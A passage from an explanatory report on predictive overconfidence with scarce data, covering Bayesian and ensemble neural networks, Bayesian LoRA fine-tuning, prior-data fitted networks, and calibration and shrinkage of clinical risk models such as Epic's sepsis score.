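| SWAG | 1.287 | 0.175 | 89% | 56% |

The MAP network's "90%" intervals contained almost nothing because its predicted variance had collapsed. For one training case, the loss is (up to a constant)

log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ 2σ²

where μ is the predicted value and σ the predicted standard deviation. If the network fits the case exactly, the second term is zero and the loss keeps falling as σ shrinks towards zero. This is the same trap as separation in logistic regression.

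The MAP network's CRPS was 44% higher than that of dropout sampling at 50 examples and 45% higher at 500, so having fewer examples within this range doesn't explain the gap. The collapsed variance could account for most of it. If errors are normal and two forecasts both have the correct mean, one with zero variance has an expected CRPS √2 times that of one with the correct variance, or 41% higher, whatever the sample size. But 500 examples are still few for a network with about 4,900 parameters, and the experiment never reaches a size at which memorising the data becomes difficult.

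The MAP network was also a weak baseline. It trained for 500 passes through the data with little to keep the variance from shrinking, and a practitioner could have stopped earlier or set a sensible minimum variance. The results are good evidence against this particular point estimate but weaker evidence against point estimates in general.

More data didn't bring the ensemble's coverage closer to 90% either. Its members learn their variances with the same loss, so most of the width of its intervals probably came from differences between their predictions. As the data grew, these differences shrank and the intervals narrowed from 0.57 to 0.44, about as fast as the predictions improved.

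### Dropout or ensembles

Zhan and colleagues compared dropout sampling with ensembles by fitting a statistical model to the repeated scores. The model accounts for both methods being trained on the same samples, and it gives the probability that dropout sampling has a better average CRPS than ensembles at a given training size.

| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Robot arm | Yacht |
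|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

Which method does best depends on the dataset and, for two datasets, also on the sample size. Some differences are small. On the energy data with 200 examples, the ensemble is almost certainly better, but only slightly, with a score of 0.090 against 0.095 (lower is better). The difference is larger on the yacht data with 100 examples, where the ensemble scored 0.122 and dropout sampling 0.179.

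Even a near-certain difference in averages may not show up in a single test. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, the probability that dropout sampling is better on average rounds to 1. But the average difference is only about 0.015, roughly the amount by which either method's score varies between samples. Zhan and colleagues calculate that if each method were run once more, dropout sampling would do better only 72% of the time.

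A companion study, *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that adding training data can temporarily make single runs less reliable. At one training size on data about bicycle hire in Seoul, a single MAP run came within 10% of the average MAP score only 6% of the time. Ensembles were also unstable at some training sizes, while dropout sampling and variational inference usually became steadier as the data grew. Changing the loss so that cases with tiny predicted variances no longer dominate training removed much of the instability, which suggests the learned variance is one cause.

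Conformal prediction's coverage on the concrete dataset fell from 93% with 30 examples to 59% with 500, of which 100 served as calibration cases. Under exchangeability, average coverage has to be at least 90%, so chance can't explain a drop this large. Perhaps the procedure departed from the standard one, or the fixed test set differed from the training pool, which could happen if the researchers split the file in its original order. If the test set did differ, every method's results on this dataset reflect distribution shift as well as scarcity.

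Someone with 50 labelled cases can't reliably choose between dropout sampling and an ensemble from a published ranking or from one split of their own data. Repeating the comparison over many random splits helps, though the splits overlap and can't replace new data. Avoiding a collapsed variance matters more than the choice between these two methods. On the four real datasets, dropout sampling, ensembles and variational inference all beat the MAP network with at least 95% probability at nearly every training-set size. Conformal prediction gave much better coverage than the MAP network but a worse CRPS on the yacht data at every size, probably in part because it used a fifth of its training examples for calibration.

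### More examples or more passes

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on more data doesn't always reduce its overconfidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder with about 395 million parameters. The encoder reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training messages and the 1,065 test messages.

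With 143 training messages, 5% of the total, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. With all 2,818, the gap was 6.6 points. Between those sizes, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose and fell without a clear trend, ranging from 4.1% with 564 messages to 9.6% with 281.

But every run made four passes through its data, so training on the smallest subset took 12 weight updates and training on the full set took 160. Khan and Misri therefore trained again on two of the subsets, this time for about 160 updates each.

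| Training messages | Passes | Weight updates | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7% | 5.3% |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

Among the runs with about 160 updates, ECE falls from 20.6% to 13.1% to 7.0% as messages are added. The network had looked well calibrated on the small subsets because training stopped before it could memorise them. This agrees with the evidence on early stopping from image networks. A learning curve for calibration is therefore hard to interpret unless the amount of training is held fixed.

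The evidence is thin because each longer run happened only once. The training program also fits temperatures on a tenth of the messages, or 14 for the smallest subset, which is probably too few to correct a badly overconfident network. Label quality also matters. When Khan and Misri replaced 10% of the full set's training labels with random wrong ones, the model became underconfident by 4.6 points on the correctly labelled test messages.

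### A posterior over the fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred examples can raise its accuracy but make its probabilities worse. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on several tasks. With 640 examples of Winogrande, a test of common sense with two options per question, accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but log loss rose too, from 1.66 to 2.61. A model that gave both options a probability of one half would have had a log loss of 0.69. On a set of mathematics problems with 1,465 training examples, accuracy barely changed and log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76. On two tasks with 10,000 examples each, accuracy rose sharply and log loss fell to below 0.3. The tasks differ in more than size, so the comparison only suggests that the number of examples explains these results.

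Averaging over all the weights of such a model is impractical, but fine-tuning usually changes only a small set of new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer. Bayesian versions put an approximate posterior on the entries of A and B, draw perhaps ten samples from it and average the predictions. Because the pretrained weights stay fixed, the average covers uncertainty about the adaptation but not about what the model learned in pretraining.

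*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares many such methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. BLoB gives each entry of A its own normal distribution. The paper's own method, DALorRA, learns a probability of switching off each of the eight components of BA. The last column of the table gives results on college physics questions for models fine-tuned on school science questions.

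| Method | Accuracy, Winogrande | ECE, Winogrande | ECE, school science | ECE, college physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 77.9% | 17.0% | 9.8% | 38.4% |
| MAP estimate | 76.9% | 18.7% | 12.2% | 38.5% |
| Dropout sampling | 78.0% | 16.1% | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 78.8% | 14.7% | 8.2% | 26.8% |
| Laplace approximation | 76.1% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| BLoB | 77.3% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
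| DALorRA | 77.4% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Weight decay, the only difference between the MAP and maximum likelihood estimates, did not improve calibration here. Ensembles were the most accurate on Winogrande but removed little of the calibration error, perhaps because all their members start from the same pretrained model and end up giving similar answers. On college physics, the maximum likelihood model was right 42% of the time. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 80%.

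Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method reduced ECE by up to 84% for models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and took about 1.2 times as much computation to train as ordinary LoRA. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, DALorRA trained faster than ordinary LoRA but took six to eight times as long to evaluate, because it averages ten predictions.

Temperature scaling may do nearly as well as a posterior, so neither comparison shows that the posterior is necessary. Samplawski and colleagues tested temperature scaling too, though the table above omits it. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model on 1,119 difficult science questions. ECE was 36.3% with maximum likelihood, 8.4% after temperature scaling and 4.5% with BLoB. On an easier set with 4,957 training questions, the figures were 20.9%, 5.6% and 5.2%. They conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated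 classifier would probably do better to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

That advice assumes a labelled validation set is available. In their Winogrande tests, Samplawski and colleagues had 30,164 validation examples, far more than the 160 to 10,234 they used for training. Someone with only 160 labelled examples in total would have to divide them between fine-tuning the model and fitting the temperature, whereas the Bayesian methods can train on all of them.

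The Winogrande tests also vary the amount of data while keeping the task and pretrained model fixed, unlike the image experiments on familiar data. With small training sets, the Bayesian methods had better log loss and calibration than the maximum likelihood and MAP estimates. As the training set grew, the methods' results converged, just as the averaged and maximum likelihood answers do for the coin. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that ignoring parameter uncertainty contributes to overconfidence when data are scarce, but it isn't proof, because the Bayesian methods also regularise training in other ways. BLoB, for instance, adds noise to the weights and penalises departures from the prior.

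### Averages that stay near one solution

Most of these posteriors cover only parameter values near one fitted adapter. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) examined what such an approximation can miss, using a network whose Bayesian average could be computed exactly. The first layer was limited to 200,000 possible settings, drawn at random. With the first layer fixed at any one of these, fitting the second layer is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact formula. The full prediction is then a weighted sum of 200,000 normal distributions.

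Several first layers often fit the training data about equally well but gave clearly different predictions for a new input. An approximation built around any one of them would understate the uncertainty.

Fisher and Marzouk constructed first layers that all fit the training data equally well. When they enlarged the network, the number of inputs and the training set in the same proportion, the predictions did not become more certain. Whether a training set is small therefore depends on the size of the model, and a large network's predictions can still depend heavily on its prior even with plenty of data. The result comes from a simple network with an artificial prior, so it suggests a risk for large models but does not show how large that risk is.

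### Networks that output the average directly

When the prior has this much influence, one option is to choose it deliberately and train a network in advance to learn the resulting average. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) does this for tabular data. Its designers write a program that generates datasets and train the network on millions of them. For each dataset, the program draws a random rule linking inputs to labels, uses it to generate a table and hides one label. The network reads the rest of the table and assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden label, and it is trained to minimize the log loss of these predictions.

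The coin from the first section shows why this produces a Bayesian average. Suppose the program draws each coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, shows the network three tosses and hides the fourth. Among simulated coins that land heads three times, the fourth toss is heads 80% of the time. Matching that frequency gives the lowest log loss, so a sufficiently trained network outputs 0.8, the same as the integral, without computing a posterior. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) gives the general result that minimising log loss on simulated data is equivalent to minimising the expected divergence from the Bayesian prediction, which provides a basis for calibration under the prior that generated the data.

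The network's weights stay fixed after training. To analyse a new table, the user feeds in the labelled rows together with the new case, and the network produces a prediction in one pass. For numerical predictions, TabPFN gives probabilities for a series of bins and TabICL gives quantiles (*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). *Survival In-Context* (2026), which adapts the approach to patient survival data, calls the choice of prior the central modelling assumption.

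*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a prior-data fitted network (PFN) into three kinds. It measures this error against the log loss of someone who knows the true rule behind each table.

- Context error comes from having a small table. After three heads, the correct Bayesian answer of 0.8 has an average log loss about 0.084 higher than that of someone who knows each coin's true probability.
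- Amortisation error comes from imperfect training. A network that answers 0.85 instead of 0.8 adds about 0.009.
- Prior error comes from real data that differ from the simulated data. If all real coins are fair, answering 0.8 after three heads has an average log loss 0.22 higher than answering 0.5, even if the network has learned the simulated coins perfectly.

More training can reduce only the amortisation error. Hülskamp and colleagues measured this error using a prior simple enough that they could also approximate the exact average by sampling. They generated labels with small random neural networks and ran 24 long sampling chains for each table. The PFN's log loss was only slightly higher than the sampler's, so the network had learned the average well. Nobody can run this check for the much more complicated priors behind the leading PFNs, and the paper leaves open how large the prior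 error is on real data.

### A point estimate that imitates an average

A PFN represents uncertainty about the rule behind a table, but its own weights are a single maximum likelihood estimate, which its designers found by minimising log loss on simulated data. With unlimited simulated data, one might expect the choice of weights to stop mattering. To test this, Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies from different random starts on separate simulated data.

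The error due to limited simulated data fell about as fast as theory predicts, roughly halving whenever the number of datasets doubled. Disagreement between the copies fell more slowly. On real tables, small versions of TabICL ranked different classes first in 9.1% of cases, and training on many more simulated datasets for the same number of steps reduced this only to 7.6%. Making the network six times as large reduced disagreement by a similarly modest amount. The disagreements were concentrated in a few cases, probably of kinds that are rare in the simulated data and so had little influence on training.

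Averaging the copies removes the part of the error on which they differ, which follows from an identity much like the one Abe and colleagues use for ensembles. The average never has a worse expected log loss than its members have on average, but it keeps any error that all members share. On tables with 1,000 rows, ensembles of four to eight networks improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1%. Methods that vary the weights around one solution usually improved it less, and one of them gave no benefit on tables with 10,000 rows, a size beyond the range it had trained on.

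An ensemble of eight full-size networks beat its average member on all 51 real datasets in one collection. Hülskamp and colleagues trained each member for only 27.5% as many steps as the official TabICL model, or 2.2 times as many steps in total, and the ensemble did about as well as that single model. As with image classifiers, one better-trained network can match an ensemble. However, an ensemble's members can train in parallel, and where they disagree helps identify some of the doubtful cases.

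These results are for log score and accuracy, which don't measure how overconfident a PFN is on a small table. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested this on simulated patients whose true risks were known. The PFNs were better calibrated than logistic regression with Firth's penalty mainly in small samples with many predictors. Even 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration for any model. On real data, the PFNs kept some of their small-sample advantage when the disease was equally common in the training and test patients, but they were not protected from miscalibration when its frequency changed. A PFN learns how common a disease is from the labelled rows it receives, so if those rows come from a hospital with a different rate, even a perfect Bayesian average over them will start from the wrong rate.

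## Clinical risk models in small cohorts and new hospitals

Researchers often fit a clinical risk model to a few hundred patients, and hospitals then use it on different kinds of patients, so the model can suffer from both scarce data and distribution shift. Many of these models are logistic regressions fitted by maximum likelihood, for which the theory is most complete. They also provide unusually direct evidence about overconfidence, because outcomes such as death or infection often appear in hospital records within days, and anyone with access to the records can compare predicted risks with actual outcomes.

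### The calibration slope

To check a risk model on new patients, statisticians fit a second, very small logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's own logit:

logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(stated risk)

The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Multiplying the logits by b is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/b. The intercept a, estimated with b fixed at 1, shows whether the risks are too high or too low overall.

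Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration*, tried to predict which stroke patients would be clearly worse two days after thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Their data covered 214 patients from one Chinese hospital, 51 (23.8%) of whom got worse. The model was an ordinary maximum likelihood logistic regression with five inputs: stroke severity, age, blood glucose, white cell count and triglycerides.

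On the patients used for fitting, the slope of such a model is always exactly 1. If some other slope had fitted them better, maximum likelihood would already have multiplied the coefficients by it. The researchers had no second group of patients, so they estimated the slope for new patients with a bootstrap check:

1. Draw 214 patients at random from the 214, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
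2. Repeat the whole fitting procedure on this sample, including filling in missing values.
3. Measure the new model's slope on the sample and on the original 214 patients, and record the difference.
4. Do this 1,000 times and subtract the average difference from the original slope of 1.

The average difference was 0.269, so the corrected slope was 0.731.

With that slope, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 78%, if the intercept leaves a patient of average risk at 23.8%. The logit of 90% is 2.20, which is 3.36 above the logit of 23.8% (−1.16). Multiplying that distance by the slope gives −1.16 + 0.731 × 3.36 = 1.29, or 78%. With an intercept of zero, the actual risk would be 83%. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.519 to 0.892, so under the first assumption the actual risk could be from about 64% to 86%.

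This model would hardly ever predict a risk of 90%. Even a 40-year-old with a very severe stroke, a glucose level and white cell count of 20 and triglycerides of 3 would get only 87%. A predicted risk of 40% is more typical of its high predictions, and that becomes 35%. The bigger problem is that the model barely separates patients who got worse from those who did not. Its corrected AUC, the chance that a random patient from the first group had a higher predicted risk than one from the second, was 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. Its Brier score was 0.180, compared with 0.182 for giving every patient the same risk of 23.8%.

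Ren and colleagues chose the five inputs after seeing results from the same records. The bootstrap check doesn't account for that choice because resampling can't repeat it, so the true slope may be lower than 0.731.

### Shrinking the coefficients

An obvious correction is to multiply all five coefficients by 0.731 and reset the intercept so that the average predicted risk matches the outcome rate. This is called uniform shrinkage. The alternative is to penalise large coefficients during fitting. Ridge regression penalises their squares, which is equivalent to MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior. The lasso penalises their absolute values and can set some coefficients to zero.

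For both repairs, the analyst has to estimate either the shrinkage factor or the strength of the penalty from the same small data set. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, showed how uncertain that estimate can be. They predicted patients' blood pressure a year ahead from seven measurements. With 262 patients, the bootstrap gave an average shrinkage factor of 0.94, and 95% of the resamples fell between 0.77 and 1.18. With 50 patients, the average was 0.78 and the 95% range was 0.43 to 1.21. The smaller data set was therefore compatible with both cutting the coefficients by more than half and enlarging them.

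They also simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 20 inputs, 15 of them pure noise, and tested each fitted model on 5,000 new patients. With the smallest samples, of around 100 patients, some methods gave calibration slopes ranging from about 0 to 5. At a slope of 5, the penalty has pulled the predictions so close to the average that the true logits vary five times as much as the predicted ones. With large samples, all the methods did about equally well, with slopes mostly between 0.8 and 1.2. Penalties beat plain maximum likelihood on average, but they were least reliable in small samples, where they were most needed.

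A shortcut formula by Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie helps explain why. It estimates the shrinkage factor as

S = 1 − P/LR

where P is the number of coefficients, not counting the intercept. LR is twice the amount by which the model's log likelihood exceeds that of a model giving everyone the same risk. A useless input raises LR by about 1 on average through chance alone, so P/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that is noise. With five coefficients and an LR of 20, S is 0.75. But if chance makes the inputs look stronger than they are, LR goes up and S moves towards 1, just when the coefficients need more shrinkage. Earlier simulations had found exactly this, a negative correlation between the estimated shrinkage and the shrinkage required.

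Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, compared the shortcut with the bootstrap in about 14,000 simulated settings, each with 250 data sets of between 100 and 5,000 patients. The shortcut's average estimate differed from the average shrinkage required by 0.077, and the bootstrap's differed by 0.024. The shortcut's error depended on how well the inputs predicted the outcome. On average, its factors were 0.10 too high for AUCs between 0.80 and 0.85, so it shrank too little, and 0.14 too low for AUCs between 0.60 and 0.65.

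The bootstrap is clearly the better choice, but being right on average gives little assurance to someone with one data set. In the examples that Pate and colleagues plotted, the bootstrap shrinkage factor varied less from sample to sample than the factor actually needed, so it could not reliably match the shrinkage needed in a particular sample.

Part of the trouble with penalties comes from how analysts choose their strength. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth. This finds the best penalty for a data set 10% smaller than the real one. Smaller data sets need heavier penalties, so the chosen penalty tends to be too heavy. In *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) first enlarge the data by sampling with replacement, for example from 900 patients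 to 1,000, so that nine tenths of the enlarged set matches the original size. They repeat this about 100 times and average the results. In simulations with roughly the recommended sample sizes, the change improved the calibration slopes of both ridge and lasso.

### How many patients are enough

For decades the usual rule was to have at least ten outcome events for every coefficient. The thrombectomy model met this rule, with 51 events for five coefficients, but still had a calibration slope of 0.73.

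In 2019, Richard Riley and colleagues proposed a formula based on the shortcut above. The analyst chooses a target for S, usually 0.9, and guesses how much of the variation in outcomes the model will explain in new patients, measured by a quantity called the Cox–Snell R². On the fitting data this quantity is larger by a factor of 1/S, which gives LR = −N log(1 − R²/S). Putting this into the shortcut and solving for the number of patients gives

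N = P ÷ [(S − 1) × log(1 − R²/S)]

With five coefficients, a target slope of 0.9 and an R² of 0.10, the required sample size N is 425, about twice the 214 patients Ren and colleagues had. Solving the same formula for the slope with 214 patients gives an expected value of about 0.82. A second requirement is to estimate the overall outcome rate to within 5 percentage points, which takes 279 patients when the rate is 23.8%. A third limits how much the apparent fit can exceed the real one. The analyst uses the largest of the three sample sizes.

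The weak point of the sample size calculation is the guessed value of R². Across the values Ren and colleagues tried, the required sample size ranged from 279 to 1,326 patients.

Martin, Riley and colleagues tested what happens when researchers follow the formula in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (2021). They simulated a population of a million people, drew 500 samples of the recommended size, fitted a model to each and measured its slope on the rest of the population. The table gives results for one of their eight settings, with ten useful inputs, an outcome rate of 20% and 898 patients per sample.

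| Method | Median slope | Range of the middle 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.12 |
| Firth's penalty | 0.93 | 0.79 to 1.14 |
| Bootstrap shrinkage | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.23 |
| Lasso | 1.01 | 0.82 to 1.30 |
| Ridge | 1.02 | 0.88 to 1.28 |

Every method did well on average, and plain maximum likelihood had a slope of about 0.9, as the formula predicted. But any one sample could produce a model whose predictions were noticeably too extreme or not extreme enough. In most of the eight settings, the typical distance from a slope of 1 was slightly larger for lasso and ridge than for maximum likelihood, even though their average slopes were closer to 1. Bootstrap shrinkage was the only method that Martin and colleagues singled out as consistently closer to 1 than maximum likelihood.

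More patients do fix this. The same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care using a model with 23 coefficients, for which the formula gave a sample size of 2,590 patients. In a random sample of that size, the corrected slope was 0.90 (interval 0.74 to 1.05). With all 28,859 patients, it was 0.99 (interval 0.94 to 1.03).

### When the inputs predict too well

The formula underestimates the sample size needed when the inputs are strong predictors. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to find the smallest sample that gave an average slope of at least 0.9 and at most a 20% chance of a slope below 0.8. The table gives their results for ten inputs and an outcome rate of 10%. The last column gives the share of models that showed signs of near-separation at the formula's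 sample size, such as a predicted risk within one in a million of 0 or 1.

| AUC | Patients by formula | Patients by simulation | Near-separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,857 | 1,746 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 755 | 904 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 519 | 769 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 366 | 693 | 35% |

At an AUC of 0.90, the formula gives a sample size little more than half of what is required. The fitting software reported no problem in any of these models.

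Near-separation, which Liang and colleagues offer as a plausible cause, can't fully explain the gap, because the gap appears before the warnings do. At an outcome rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.85, the formula was 39% short, but only 0.5% of the models showed a warning. A warning can also appear without near-separation, because some patients really do have tiny risks when the outcome is rare and the inputs are strong. At an outcome rate of 5% and an AUC of 0.90, the safest of 652 patients would typically have a true logit of about −11, close to the warning level of −12. A simpler cause may be the coefficient inflation that Sur and Candès derived, which grows with the spread of the true logits and therefore with the AUC.

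Pate and colleagues found the same pattern in a much wider range of settings. Samples sized by the formula to reach a slope of 0.9 gave a median slope of 0.843 for AUCs between 0.80 and 0.85, and 0.935 for AUCs between 0.60 and 0.65. They also sized samples by simulation. They generated artificial patients with the expected outcome rate and AUC, fitted models to them, and raised the sample size until the average slope reached the target. This gave a median slope of about 0.90 at every AUC.

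Someone who looks only at the AUC can miss the problem. Liang and colleagues drew 1,492 patients, the number given by the formula, from a public stroke data set. Maximum likelihood with 15 coefficients gave a corrected slope of 0.802 and an AUC of 0.796. Ridge regression gave a slope of 1.013 and an AUC of 0.794. The two models rank patients almost equally well, but the maximum likelihood model is overconfident.

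### Epic's sepsis score

All the slopes so far are for new patients from the same population the model was developed on. External validation tests a model on patients from somewhere else. A closely watched example in American hospitals is a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical records company Epic.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a penalised logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several external validations, including one published by Michigan Medicine researchers in 2021, found poor discrimination and calibration. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports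 that the AUC across such studies ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. One suspected fault was the use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had already noticed the problem.

The second version, from 2022, is a large collection of decision trees that each health system can retrain on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each retrained it. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC that ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site.

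| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| AUC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

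At MetroHealth, only 20% of the visits that reached a score of 35 on the 0-to-100 scale involved sepsis, so the score is not a percentage chance of sepsis. The same score also indicates different levels of concern at different sites. Even after local training, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that a score of 60 is not a 60% risk. They retrained version 2 on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The calibration error was 0.05, which is large when only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis. Predicting 2.9% for every visit would have given an error of zero. On the usual definition of the measure, scores that were too low could contribute at most 0.029, because no score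 can go below zero, so at least 0.021 must have come from scores that were too high.

### Case mix, outcome rate and recording practice

Hospitals differ in which patients they see, how common the outcome is, and how staff record patient data and outcomes, and each of these affects a model in a different way.

Changed case mix is a form of covariate shift. In Michigan and Oregon, fewer than half of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. The rest developed later, often in patients with complicated illnesses, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such cases are harder to predict. Even a model that predicts the right risk for every kind of patient could have a lower AUC at a hospital with many such cases. A model whose predictions are right only on average can also become overconfident, as in the earlier example of two groups.

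A change in the outcome rate is the easiest difference to correct if it is a pure label shift, because the hospital only has to rescale the odds. For example, 7.1% of visits involved sepsis in Oregon and 2.2% did at MetroHealth, so if a calibrated model is moved from Oregon to MetroHealth, a stated risk of 30% should become 11%.

Recording practice changes a model's inputs, the outcome it predicts, or both. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how fast they produce one. Dutta and colleagues compared three official definitions of sepsis on the same visits. The definition common in research gave a sepsis rate of 2.9%, with a calibration error of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.89. The one behind hospital quality reports gave a rate of 1.2%, with an error of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.94, and the one for public health surveillance gave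 2.0%, with an error of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.85. The model ranked patients best under the quality-report definition, but its calibration was worst there because it had learned from a definition with more than twice as many cases.

The inputs can also reflect doctors' habits. Under the research definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first lactate test order, which doctors often place when they suspect sepsis. It didn't fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, so the size of this effect is unclear.

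### Updating a model at a new hospital

A hospital with its own records can repair an imported model in three ways, which need increasing amounts of local data.

The smallest adjustment is to re-estimate only the intercept. This multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which is the right correction for a changed outcome rate. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of local cases. With 100 cases it is about 0.1, so the hospital can estimate the odds to within a factor of about 1.2. With 25 cases, the factor is about 1.5.

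The slope comes next and corrects predicted risks that are too extreme or too moderate. Its standard error is roughly that of the intercept divided by the standard deviation of the model's logits, so it is smaller when the model's predictions are more spread out. With 100 local cases, the 95% margin is about ±0.2 for a model with an AUC of 0.76 and about ±0.55 for one with an AUC of 0.60. With that many cases, a hospital that imported a model as weak as the thrombectomy one could hardly tell a slope of 0.73 from 1.

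Neither repair changes the order in which the model ranks patients. If an input has a different meaning at the new hospital, patients with the same old score can have quite different risks, and correcting the score cannot separate them. The hospital then has to refit the coefficients, which brings back the sample-size problem. With the R² of 0.10 used earlier, the formula gives 1,274 patients for 15 coefficients, and probably more if the inputs are strong. Tree ensembles may need far more, and Mass General Brigham used its 250,000 visits. A compromise is to refit with a prior centred on the imported coefficients, so that they move only as far as the local data support.

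### Several causes at once

Field data can show that a model is overconfident without showing why. Michigan had the lowest AUC of the four systems, but it also had the fewest cases from the emergency department, the most cases without an early blood count and the second-highest sepsis rate. Four sites that differ in at least these three ways are too few to determine how much each difference contributed to the low AUC.

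The score's history is just as hard to interpret. Version 1 was poorly calibrated even though it had a penalty, so a missing penalty was not the cause of the poor calibration. Version 2 changed the type of model and added local training. Every site in the comparison had retrained it, so either change could explain the improvement.

Alerts also change the outcomes used to judge them. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, it can help create a recorded case, because the research definition requires both. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch to version 2. This is reassuring, but the old version was already triggering alerts before the switch, so the earlier rates were subject to the same influence. The test at Mass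 General Brigham avoided this problem because doctors couldn't see the scores.

Researchers can separate some causes of overconfidence. A bootstrap check on the original patients estimates how much of it comes from fitting the model to too few patients. If the calibration slope is 0.95 in that check and 0.70 at a new hospital, most of the drop below the ideal slope of 1 must have another cause. To isolate the effect of recording practice, researchers can keep the patients and scores fixed and change only the definition of the outcome, as the Mass General Brigham study did.

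## Language models that answer confidently when wrong

A language model usually outputs text with no probability attached, so a made-up date looks the same as a correct one. A clinical risk model, by contrast, outputs a number that a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that the reader doesn't see. Developers first fit these distributions by maximum likelihood on a huge collection of text.

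### Words that never appeared

The simplest language models are tables of counts. In the ten-word text "the dog saw the cat and the cat saw me", the word "the" appears three times, followed once by "dog" and twice by "cat". The maximum likelihood estimates for the word after "the" are therefore 1/3 for "dog", 2/3 for "cat" and zero for every other word. If a new text contains "the horse", the model's log loss on that text is infinite. The estimate for the coin that landed heads three times had the same problem, but it is worse for language because most reasonable word sequences don't appear even in a very large sample.

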